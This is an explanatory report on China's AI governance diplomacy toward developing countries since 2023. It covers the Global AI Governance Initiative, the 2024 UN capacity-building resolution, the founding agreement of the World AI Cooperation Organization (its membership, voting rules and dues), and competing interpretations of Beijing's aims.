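# China's AI governance diplomacy toward the Global South

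## What China has proposed to developing countries since 2023

Since October 2023, China has made a series of proposals to the Global South about how states should govern artificial intelligence (AI) and how poorer countries can get a share of it. The Global South is the usual name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, which differ widely in wealth and in their ability to use AI. The first proposal was a two-page statement of principles. By July 2026 the series had led to a treaty organisation in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 states had signed its founding agreement. Chinese officials justify the effort by pointing to the AI divide, the gap between and within countries in access to AI and in the ability to build it. As a remedy they offer capacity-building, which means help with the skills, infrastructure,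 data and institutions a country needs to use and develop AI.

This kind of diplomacy is often called soft power, though people use the term to mean different things.

### Soft power in a narrow and a wide sense

The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term "soft power" near the end of the Cold War. In *Soft Power and Higher Education*, he used it to mean getting what one wants by attracting others rather than forcing or paying them. He traced it to three sources, each with a condition: a country's culture, where people find it attractive; its political values, when the government lives up to them at home and abroad; and its foreign policy, when others see it as legitimate and as having moral authority. Soft power therefore depends partly on the audience, so nobody can measure it by listing what a government has said or spent.

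Nye also placed ways of influencing others on a spectrum from coercion, through economic inducement and agenda-setting, to pure attraction. Coercion and inducement are hard power because they change what others do, while agenda-setting and attraction are soft power because they change what others want or think worth asking for. A state sets the agenda, mainly through institutions, by arranging the available choices so that some preferences seem too unrealistic to voice. Social Europe's *The Future of American Soft Power* (2025) describes the same scheme as sticks, carrots and honey, and says that an attractive country can offer fewer carrots.

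Writers began to use "soft power" more loosely when they applied the term to China. In *China's Charm Offensive in Southeast Asia*, Kurlantzick observed in 2006 that China and its neighbours both used it for everything outside the security realm, including investment and aid, and adopted the same usage. Kurlantzick added that Nye's original definition had also excluded formal diplomacy. This does not quite match Nye's text, which lists foreign policy among the three sources of soft power and treats agenda-setting through institutions as soft. A resolution that China steers through the United Nations (UN) can therefore count as soft power in Nye's sense, but a subsidised data centre cannot. Tábor and Jenne, in *Stretching the 'Soft Power' Concept from Washington to Beijing*, note that Nye wrote for Americans worried about national decline, but that two decades later people widely associated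 soft power with the challengers to American dominance.

Much of what China now offers developing countries is material, including data, computing power and technical help. Whether this counts as soft power depends on the definition. Under the broad definition, all of it does. Under Nye's, a government that endorses a Chinese proposal in the hope of getting a data centre is responding to a material incentive, and its endorsement is evidence of attraction only to the extent that the government would have endorsed the proposal anyway.

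### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum. The forum brings together governments that take part in the Belt and Road, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, so his first audience consisted largely of states that already did business with China. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) tied the Initiative to three broader programmes of Xi's, on development, security and "civilization". Five days after the speech, China's ambassador to the UN asked the Secretary-General to circulate the Initiative's text as a General Assembly document under five agenda items (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). Two of the items concern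 technology and sustainable development, and the others concern information security, the convention on biological weapons, and crime committed with digital technology.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Most of it sets out general principles: AI should stay under human control, developers should protect personal data, and regulators should sort systems by risk. Four passages are specifically about developing countries.

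One proposal is that suppliers selling AI abroad should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". The practical appeal for a government that imports nearly all its AI is that the foreign vendor bears the duty. The proposal also makes local law the standard, whatever that law permits, which is the first objection from critics of the sovereignty language. China made a similar pitch before its AI diplomacy began. Kurlantzick described Chinese leaders in Southeast Asia promising "win-win" relations without demands about governance or economic models, and contrasting this with American sanctions and conditions.

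China also proposes that all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", should have equal rights to develop and use AI. "Social system" is a diplomatic term that covers both one-party states and democracies, and the right belongs to states. China calls for making AI technologies available to the public on open-source terms, which leave anyone free to use and adapt them.

The document's most pointed language is in the same paragraph, where China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. China names no country, but the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China presents its grievance as one that developing countries share, but because Chinese companies had the money for the chips and lacked only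 the licences, a rule against export controls would do far more for China than for a country that could not afford them.

China calls for more "representation and voice" for developing countries, for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules", and for assistance to close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. It also supports UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. The passage doesn't specify any sum of money, number of training places or date.

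Two other features of the Initiative are relevant to what happened at the UN. It refers to the "rights and interests" of humanity and of various groups, but never uses the phrase "human rights". It is also less statist than its reputation might suggest. Diplomats distinguish multilateral governance, by states alone, from multistakeholder governance, which also includes companies, experts and civil society. In the Initiative, China welcomes the participation of companies, research institutes, civil organisations and individuals, and encourages the involvement of "multiple stakeholders", with "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries".

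### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States brought a resolution on AI to the UN General Assembly before China did. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024 as resolution 78/265, its first on AI. The United States and its partners had submitted the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), ten days earlier with 55 listed sponsors, not including China. China signed on "at the last minute", according to Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024). Axios' *Scoop* (2024) described this as a rare diplomatic victory for the United States. An American official said that the drafters had accepted most of the edits suggested by Russia, China and Cuba.

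That text already covered capacity-building. In its first operative paragraph, the Assembly resolves to bridge AI and other digital divides, and the fourth lists ways to help developing countries, including connectivity and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". The text puts more emphasis on its sixth paragraph, which has seventeen lettered items on matters such as testing, watermarking, privacy and human oversight. In the fifth, the Assembly calls on states to refrain from or stop using AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

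Three months later, on 25 June 2024, China and 27 other states, all of them developing countries, tabled their own draft resolution on AI capacity-building. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July as resolution 78/311, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The resolution covers only civilian AI and, like the American one, is not binding. It creates no fund, but encourages richer states to increase financing and technical assistance. It also asks the Secretary-General to report, "within existing resources", on the difficulties developing countries face. Bloomberg called the resolution largely symbolic.

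Chinese officials most often cite the resolution's breadth of support. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) reported "over 140 countries saying yes", although there was no vote and the figure counts sponsors. The UN General Assembly record shows that 114 states joined the original 28 sponsors, for a total of 142. The sponsors include the United States, Britain, Russia and Ukraine, but not India, Mexico or Argentina.

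Sponsoring China's resolution required nothing of a government, and the United States sponsored it too, so sponsorship is weak evidence that a country was drawn to China. It is better evidence of China's ability to set the agenda. China chose a subject that no government wanted to be seen opposing, and the Assembly devoted its second AI resolution to it. The two resolutions also did not divide developing countries into camps. Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were early sponsors of both drafts, and Zambia later became China's main partner in the follow-up.

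### What survived from the Initiative

Chinese state media presented the resolution as a UN version of the Initiative. *UN Adopts China's Resolution on AI Cooperation* (Li, 2024), an article in the official *Science and Technology Daily*, says the resolution "embodies the core principles" of the Initiative. A comparison of the two texts supports this claim for development assistance but hardly at all for the rest.

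| The Initiative, October 2023 | Resolution 78/311, July 2024 |
|---|---|
| Respect for "national sovereignty" | The word does not occur |
| "Equal rights to develop and use AI" | "Equal opportunities", "while respecting intellectual property rights" |
| No "ideological lines" or "exclusive groups" | A "non-discriminatory business environment" |
| No "unilateral coercive measures" | Concern about "actions inconsistent with international law" and the UN Charter |
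| UN discussions on an institution to govern AI | A "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation |
| AI technologies on open-source terms | Open-source software and open models have benefits and "potential risks" |
| No mention of human rights | Five mentions of human rights |

Sovereignty is the most obvious element that was dropped from the resolution. The word does not appear in the text, nor does any reference to internal affairs, although analysts sometimes describe the resolution as linking AI to sovereignty. The closest language is a requirement that help should fit developing countries' "national needs, policies and priorities", a phrase that occurs three times. The American-led resolution contains the same phrase, so it can hardly be considered a Chinese addition.

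A trace of the objection to exclusive groups remains in paragraph 6, where the Assembly calls for fair, open and non-discriminatory business conditions and ties them to AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy". The call for open conditions suits China, but the quoted phrase comes from the title of the American resolution, and a government could use it to argue that limits on systems it distrusts fall outside the paragraph. On the day of adoption, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the language on business conditions to attack a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. He said such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment, Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. A spokesman for the US mission, Nate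 Evans, said negotiation had made the text further the approach Washington set out in March.

Developing countries had a third way to read paragraph 6. Correa (2024) wrote *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building* as head of the South Centre, a think tank whose members are developing states. Correa read the paragraph together with the passage on open-source software and open models, and called the combination crucial because open models can help developing countries deploy and build AI. Correa did not discuss American investment rules.

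The language on coercive measures shrank further, to one line in the preamble that notes with concern how "actions inconsistent with international law and the Charter" could hinder AI development and cooperation. This looks like a shortened version of a familiar UN formula. In the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan, states urge one another to refrain from unilateral economic measures that are not in accordance with international law and the Charter. The AI resolution drops the unilateral economic measures and keeps only the legal qualifier. Diplomats who know the formula may read the line as a reference to sanctions, but others will find nothing objectionable in it.

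Fu told reporters that China also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance. The text the Assembly adopted is narrower, giving the UN a "central" role in international development cooperation and an "important" one in AI capacity-building. It does not include the proposed governing institution.

Resolution 78/311 mentions human rights five times. Two of the mentions are in the titles of older documents, but the other three are substantive, including a statement in paragraph 3 that states must respect human rights and fundamental freedoms. The resolution also repeatedly names companies, civil society, the media, academia and technical communities as partners. Its human rights language is milder than the March resolution's, and it has no equivalent of the March call to stop using systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

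The UN General Assembly text that 142 states sponsored omits the most distinctively Chinese parts of the Initiative, but it is unclear how much of this was a concession by China. The draft of 25 June has the same wording as the adopted text, so the bargaining took place before China and its partners tabled it, over four rounds of consultations among member states by Xinhua's count. China may have fought for sovereignty language and lost, or it may have left it out from the start to attract sponsors.

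### From principles to infrastructure and institutions

After the resolution was adopted, China began to announce programmes to support it. On 25 September 2024, China and Zambia hosted a high-level meeting in New York during the General Assembly's annual debate. The audience included the president of Serbia and ministers from Indonesia and Zambia, and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, put attendance at more than 80 countries and international organisations. In his address, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, the foreign minister, Wang (2024), announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarised the plan as five "visions", which respond to the expectations of the Global South, and ten actions. The plan sets out what China itself will do, while the resolution encourages states in general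 to help.

China and Zambia also set up the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. In UN usage, a group of friends is an informal circle of states that meet around a shared subject. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the group was formed after the July resolution, which China tabled with a "core group" of states, so at least one account is wrong to credit the Group of Friends with tabling it. The group first met on 3 December 2024, which Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* treats as the date of its formal establishment. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* describes the meeting as a follow-up to the resolution, China's September plan and the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation from the same autumn.

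More than 80 countries sent representatives to the group's launch. China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation* lists the United States, Britain and France among them, alongside Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia. Attendance is weak evidence of support, and Western diplomats had their own reasons to observe. Unlike the resolution, the group gave China a standing forum on the subject, which it co-chairs with an African state.

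In July 2025 the main activity moved from New York to Shanghai, which hosts China's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference. On 26 July the conference issued the thirteen-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The plan opens by describing AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". Because it was issued in the conference's name, the plan lacks the standing of a text adopted by the General Assembly, and China did not have to negotiate it with 192 other states.

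China's Action Plan for Global AI Governance is more concrete than its 2023 Initiative. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates technical standards in the United States, summarised the plan in *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) as covering infrastructure, the use of AI in particular sectors, data quality and security, an open ecosystem, sustainability, and cooperation to bridge the digital divide. PPC Land, a trade news site, highlighted safety, infrastructure and data standards. Standards determine which products work together, so a country that builds its data systems to a specification written by Chinese engineers will find Chinese equipment easier to add later, whether or not it agrees with the Initiative's principles.

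ANSI also noted that the White House had released its own AI plan a few days earlier, and governments could compare the two. China proposed WAICO on the same day as the Action Plan, returning to the idea of an international institution, which had dropped out of the UN text a year earlier.

Two later documents continue the turn toward practical matters. In September 2025, at a UN-week meeting on Xi's development programme, China proposed the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), published by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, on integrating AI deeply into countries' economies and societies. On 17 July 2026, the day after the WAICO agreement was signed, Chinese government departments released a plan covering eight areas. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists among them a larger supply of high-quality data, better access to computing power,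 and open-source development. On Nye's spectrum, these offers are closer to inducement than the 2023 principles were, and a government can accept them without finding anything about China attractive. The Initiative came from the president and the foreign ministry, while the lead author of the 2026 plan was the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministry that plans China's economy.

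## How the World AI Cooperation Organization works

WAICO went from proposal to signed treaty in just under a year. Li Qiang, China's premier, announced the idea in outline on 26 July 2025 in his keynote speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described it as a body that would set global standards and offer the Global South training, research partnerships and shared open-source models. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Xi Jinping's appearance at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025 among the steps that followed. CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster, reported in June that China was speeding up its preparations.

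Representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, while Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from the president's office. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that the next day Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. His presence lent the ceremony some of the UN's standing, but WAICO is independent of the UN. The UN has its own scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session the same month.

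### The members

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists the first 37 signatories by region, with Russia under Asia, in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 and 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
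| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia | 3 |

SESEC describes the eight later states as acceding to the agreement, but Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that they signed it. A state that accedes to a treaty consents to be bound in a single step, whereas a signatory normally still has to ratify the treaty before it is bound. Chinese officials call all the signatories "founding members", although most are not yet bound by the agreement.

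On 9 November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the agreement had 38 signatories but did not name the newest one, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The estimate is generous, since these countries have about 3.3 billion people, or some 40% of the world's population, including 1.4 billion in China. The list includes no EU members or Pacific island states.

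### What the agreement covers

Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has analysed the main articles. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to develop human-centred AI that is available to all, expand international cooperation, bridge the AI divide, and deal jointly with AI's risks. The second purpose includes an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, which resembles the language on business conditions that China obtained in resolution 78/311.

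Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and sets out what it can do:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among members;
- strengthen cooperation on capacity-building;
- align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
- promote joint scientific work and an open-source ecosystem;
- promote global AI governance and its convergence with the UN process;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

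The matching platform is the most commercial of these functions. Few members sell advanced AI systems abroad, so it would mostly introduce buyers to Chinese suppliers, at least at first. The work on standards could have a longer-lasting effect on what members buy.

Three days after the signing, the Xinhua report *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) listed three priorities for the new organisation. The first is capacity-building, the second is the matching platform and projects to spread AI through members' economies, and the third is support for the UN's role in AI governance. The list omits managing the risks of AI, which is one of the four purposes in Article 2.

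WAICO's functions under Article 3 do not include enforcing AI rules. It has no mandate to inspect a member's AI systems, hear complaints or impose penalties, and neither of its two organs is a court. 孙 and 周 describe WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and say that joining will not affect a country's cooperation with third parties or place "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development.

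The word "unnecessary" allows constraints that members consider necessary. Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from UN deliberations. Such binding rules would require Council decisions to bind even the members that voted against them, and Magliveras cites no article that gives decisions this force. Members' clearest duty is to pay the annual contribution.

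### Who decides

The agreement creates only two organs. Under Article 6, the Council, made up of the member states, makes decisions and the Secretariat carries them out. The Council elects its Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", so a Chinese chair is possible but not guaranteed. Magliveras notes that the agreement doesn't define the Chairperson's powers and expects the Council to define them in its rules of procedure.

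The Council can also set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. According to SESEC, it may admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers. SESEC's summary does not mention observer status for companies or civil society, so on this point WAICO looks more strictly multilateral than the 2023 Initiative, in which China welcomed "multiple stakeholders".

Under Article 7, a plenary session needs a quorum of two-thirds of all members, and the Council decides by consensus. If it cannot reach consensus "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it.

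With 29 members, at least 20 have to attend to make up two-thirds. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes to reach two-thirds. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but 13 out of 20 is only 65%. The table shows the results for three sizes of membership, assuming that each member has one vote and that everyone present votes.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed at bare quorum | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that block if all attend |
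|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

With 38 members, 18 states, less than half of the membership, could carry a decision. The number could fall further if the WAICO Council adopts the UN General Assembly's rule that states that abstain do not count as voting. A session of 26 members with eight abstentions would then need only 12 votes in favour.

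China has no veto under this rule. With all 38 Council members present, it would need 12 allies to block a decision and 25 to pass one over opposition. However, the Council seeks consensus before voting, so any determined member can delay a decision. Most of China's influence will probably come from having proposed the organisation, hosting its headquarters in Shanghai and having far more AI to offer than nearly any other member.

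### Who pays

Under Article 9, WAICO can draw on members' annual contributions, outside funding and "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects". The Council will set each member's annual contribution using its class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The UPU sorts countries into ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed. WAICO may also consider a member's level of development and capacity to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the UPU's system.

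One possible reason is that the postal scale is flatter than the UN's. The UN bases its dues largely on national income, and on its current scale China would owe about three-quarters of the 37 known signatories' total dues. Postal classes run from 50 units down to one, with half a unit for the least developed countries. If China paid 50 units and the other 37 members of a 38-member WAICO averaged five, China's share would be about a fifth. This is only an illustration, because the Council has not yet set the actual scale. With dues divided this way, the budget would look much less like China's own, but poorer members would pay more.

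The flatter scale does not limit what China can give, because Article 9 also allows contributions from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities. Magliveras presumes that "governments" here means those of non-members. Even so, a Chinese AI company could provide money or other assistance on top of China's dues. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and none may restrict or distort WAICO's purposes or functions. Magliveras mentions no cap on the share of the budget that can come from one donor or from one country's companies. Thirteen members of a full 38-member Council could block a gift, but they would be turning down money that pays for their own training programmes.

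Magliveras takes the phrase "revenue from projects" to mean that WAICO may sell services to members and non-members. If it earned fees from projects that began on its matching platform, it would have a financial interest in deals on which it might also be advising governments. The financial regulations, which the Council has yet to adopt, could rule this out.

### Three ratifications

Article 15 brings the agreement into force after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify. The Standing Committee of its legislature, the National People's Congress, voted to do so on 6 November 2026, Xinhua reported in *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Guo said three days later that this showed China's "sincere" wish to advance the preparations for WAICO, which implies the organisation was not yet operating. Russia followed, and on 18 November Казаков (2026) reported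 in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* that the Russian government had accepted the agreement and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China.

Acceptance is another way to consent to a treaty. If it counts under Article 15, as it normally would, China and Russia have given two of the three consents that WAICO needs. The organisation has a signed text and a planned headquarters, and Xinhua announced its creation in July, but it will not legally exist until a third state consents.

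The low threshold lets WAICO start early, but it could start with very few members. With three members, two make a quorum, and if both vote, both have to agree. If one of the two abstains and abstentions do not count as votes, the other can decide alone. Magliveras warns that WAICO would then amount to a bilateral arrangement, which would defeat the purpose of founding an international organisation. Magliveras writes that the organisers presumably expect the signatories to ratify at nearly the same time, but that nothing guarantees it.

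A small first Council would have the most influence over the rules that the agreement leaves open. Its members could adopt the rules of procedure, define the Chairperson's role, set the scale of contributions, write the financial regulations and set up the first working groups, including any on technical standards. States that ratified later could reopen these choices, but they would need consensus or a two-thirds majority to change them. Governments that want a say in how WAICO runs therefore have a reason to ratify quickly. Those that signed mainly as a courtesy to China may ratify after most of the rules are settled.

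The first members would also control admission. Article 10 opens membership to all states and sets no criteria, but the Council approves applications. Under Article 17, a member can leave by giving written notice of a departure date at least a year away, but it still owes any contributions that fell due while it belonged.

China used much the same method a year earlier to found the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong. The organisation helps states and companies settle disputes by agreement. Thirty-three states signed its convention on 30 May 2025. The signatories included Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Cambodia, Serbia, Belarus and Cuba, which all later signed the WAICO agreement. The convention also needed only three ratifications to take effect, and the organisation opened in October 2025. Its first secretary-general was Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong.

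WAICO has moved more slowly, since China's own ratification alone took nearly four months. Its job is also harder. A mediation body can be useful with few members because it needs only two parties who agree to bring it a dispute, but WAICO is meant to align technical standards and match suppliers with buyers, which requires many active members and a working Secretariat. SESEC reported after the first 37 signatures that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Article 6 requires geographical balance for the Council's Chairperson, but Magliveras mentions no similar rule for the head of the Secretariat, who will run the organisation day to day in Shanghai.

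## Three readings of China's aims

Observers mainly explain China's campaign as a development partnership, an export of state-centred norms, or a new label for projects China was already running. These readings can overlap, since a training course that ran under another name before 2023 can both help a ministry and spread Chinese regulatory habits. Observers disagree about which of these matters most, and therefore about what a developing country gains or gives up by taking part.

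### Development partnership

In his Shanghai speech of 17 July, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) presented the campaign as a matter of justice. He called for capacity-building to "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI", and said China was answering "the call of the Global South" by setting up WAICO. He promised that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. China would also develop AI application centres with six groups of states, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

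Developing countries do lack digital access and infrastructure. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, puts internet use at 93% of people in high-income countries and about 27% in low-income ones. Africa has some 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total. The report finds a similar gap in influence. Developing countries have the most say in forums such as the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, and the least in the standards bodies and export-control arrangements that shape what they can buy.

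Guterres (2026), in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, gave this reading its most prominent endorsement. Speaking at the same event as Xi, he warned against repeating historical injustices in new technologies and called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success". But he did not present WAICO as the place to govern AI. Xinhua quoted his remark that every nation needs a seat at the table but left out the next sentence, where he said the table "has now been built" through the UN's own Global Dialogue. He also said human rights must be protected, a subject Xi's speech does not mention.

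Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, spoke for the countries at which China's AI diplomacy is aimed. According to the Kazakh presidency's account, *The Head of State addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Akorda, 2026), he said that "no country should remain only a consumer" of AI and called this a question of fairness. He offered to host WAICO's first meeting and its Central Asian office, and asked for common standards for testing and certifying AI systems. Some of the speech was a guest's courtesy, such as calling Xi "a great leader of historic scale", but his offers and requests show that his government wants a share in running the organisation as well as help from it.

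Chinese scholars add that the help should come without political conditions. Yao (2026), in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, another Fudan report, argues that China should not make any political system, governance model or set of values a precondition for cooperation, or require partners to cut ties with other suppliers. Yao offers this as advice, not as a finding about what China has done. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, went further in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*. He called the idea that China would use technical assistance to impose its values "a far-fetched fantasy", and said he was sure China would welcome the United States into the effort.

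Cai and Guan are more cautious, partly because they doubt that the Global South has one set of needs. They sort its members into four types by what each can do and what it wants:

- most African Union members put development first;
- ASEAN's members balance rules that come from Europe, the United States and China;
- India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to write their own;
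- Pacific and Caribbean island states work mainly through regional bodies and the UN.

They expect these countries to form loose coalitions on subjects such as the price of computing power, not a "third pole" in AI governance. They also think that getting developing countries to sign is easy. The harder test is whether those countries can evaluate models, regulate procurement, build datasets and get computing power.

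Cai and Guan apply that test to China's most popular offer, its open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. "Free to download is emphatically not free to use", they write, because running a model takes chips and engineers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released just before the Shanghai conference, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Even at half a byte each, the parameters would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary office server has.

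Developing countries' need for help is real, so the best objections to the partnership reading concern the scale and terms of that help. Spread over roughly 130 developing countries, 5,000 training places come to fewer than eight per country per year. The claim about political conditions is also too strong. China has long expected the countries it aids not to recognise Taiwan, and it sometimes seems to expect more. In May 2026, *China's Disruption of RightsCon is a Wake-Up Call* (Caster 2026) blamed China for disrupting a digital rights conference in Zambia, which co-chairs China's Group of Friends at the UN. Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, had planned sessions there on Chinese influence.

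Other conditions are technical. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) describes how Chinese firms bundle telecom networks, data centres and applications. This gives a government that buys one layer a reason to buy the next from the same source, and makes it costly to leave, according to the paper. Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations in Shanghai, told Eco-Business that WAICO could give Chinese firms a "first-mover advantage" in new markets.

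None of this shows that the recipients lose out, since aid can benefit both donor and recipient. The narrower claim that China asks less than Western donors do about how a government treats its own citizens also holds up fairly well. Critics of the campaign agree that China asks less, and they worry about this.

### Export of state-centred norms

These critics see China as promoting cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state decides how to govern digital technology and information on its territory. In their view, a government that adopts this principle can cite it to answer objections to surveillance or censorship.

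In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) describes how the principle could spread. He expects China to use WAICO to build a preliminary consensus on AI governance and then to coordinate members' positions at the UN. Technology exports and training would expand China's material power, and the diplomacy would make its state-centred approach look legitimate. Basu calls these "two sides of the same coin". He adds that China faces less competition from the United States, because at the start of 2026 the Trump administration withdrew from two international groups that promoted human rights online and trained governments in cybersecurity.

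Caster describes a slower process in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Slovak research institute. He argues that institutions matter because they can bring governments together, train officials and set technical standards, and that this routine work gradually changes what people accept as international best practice. WAICO could have this effect without replacing any UN body. It would only have to make China's approach seem normal to its members, who could then promote it in more influential forums.

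Models could carry norms too. Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Communist Party's information controls are part of Chinese AI models and spread wherever people adopt them. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, but Cai and Guan say that developing countries cannot independently audit such models or substantially change their core behaviour, because the developers do not disclose the training data.

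All three arguments are stronger on what China promotes than on what other countries adopt. Basu's best UN precedent, the 2024 capacity-building resolution, never mentions the national sovereignty he reads into it. By November 2026, 38 states had signed the WAICO agreement, up from 29 at the July ceremony. They make up only a fifth of the UN's 193 members, so even if united they would have to persuade many others. The agreement does contain some of Xi's vocabulary, and Lingua Sinica traces the agreement's phrase "people-centered approach" to the 2023 Initiative. But governments had already declared their commitment to a "people-centred" information society at a UN summit in 2003, so the phrase committed signatories to little that was new.

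For Caster's mechanism to work, trained officials must return to jobs with real authority, want to apply what they learned, and write rules their country would not have written anyway. The evidence on the last step gives his argument little support. *China's AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, published by IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, cites the Norway-based researcher Ilaria Carrozza on Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines. All three take part in China's Digital Silk Road, the digital branch of the Belt and Road, but their governments did not import Chinese rules along with the technology. They drew on their own political traditions and on norms from the EU and the UN.

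Basu also says that internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread mainly for domestic reasons, including in democracies such as India. He thinks developing countries are unlikely to align fully with China's vision. He wrote in May 2026 that they had not backed its proposed institutions either, but 29 signatures two months later made that judgment out of date. Caster himself calls China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" so far.

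One version of this reading requires no export. Global Voices' *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025) reports that China has shown that a modern economy can coexist with strong censorship, and that this combination has admirers elsewhere in Asia. This would be soft power in Nye's sense, though it works on rulers and perhaps not on their people. Its effect is hard to separate from existing demand, since a government that already wants to censor may admire China's example but would have censored without it.

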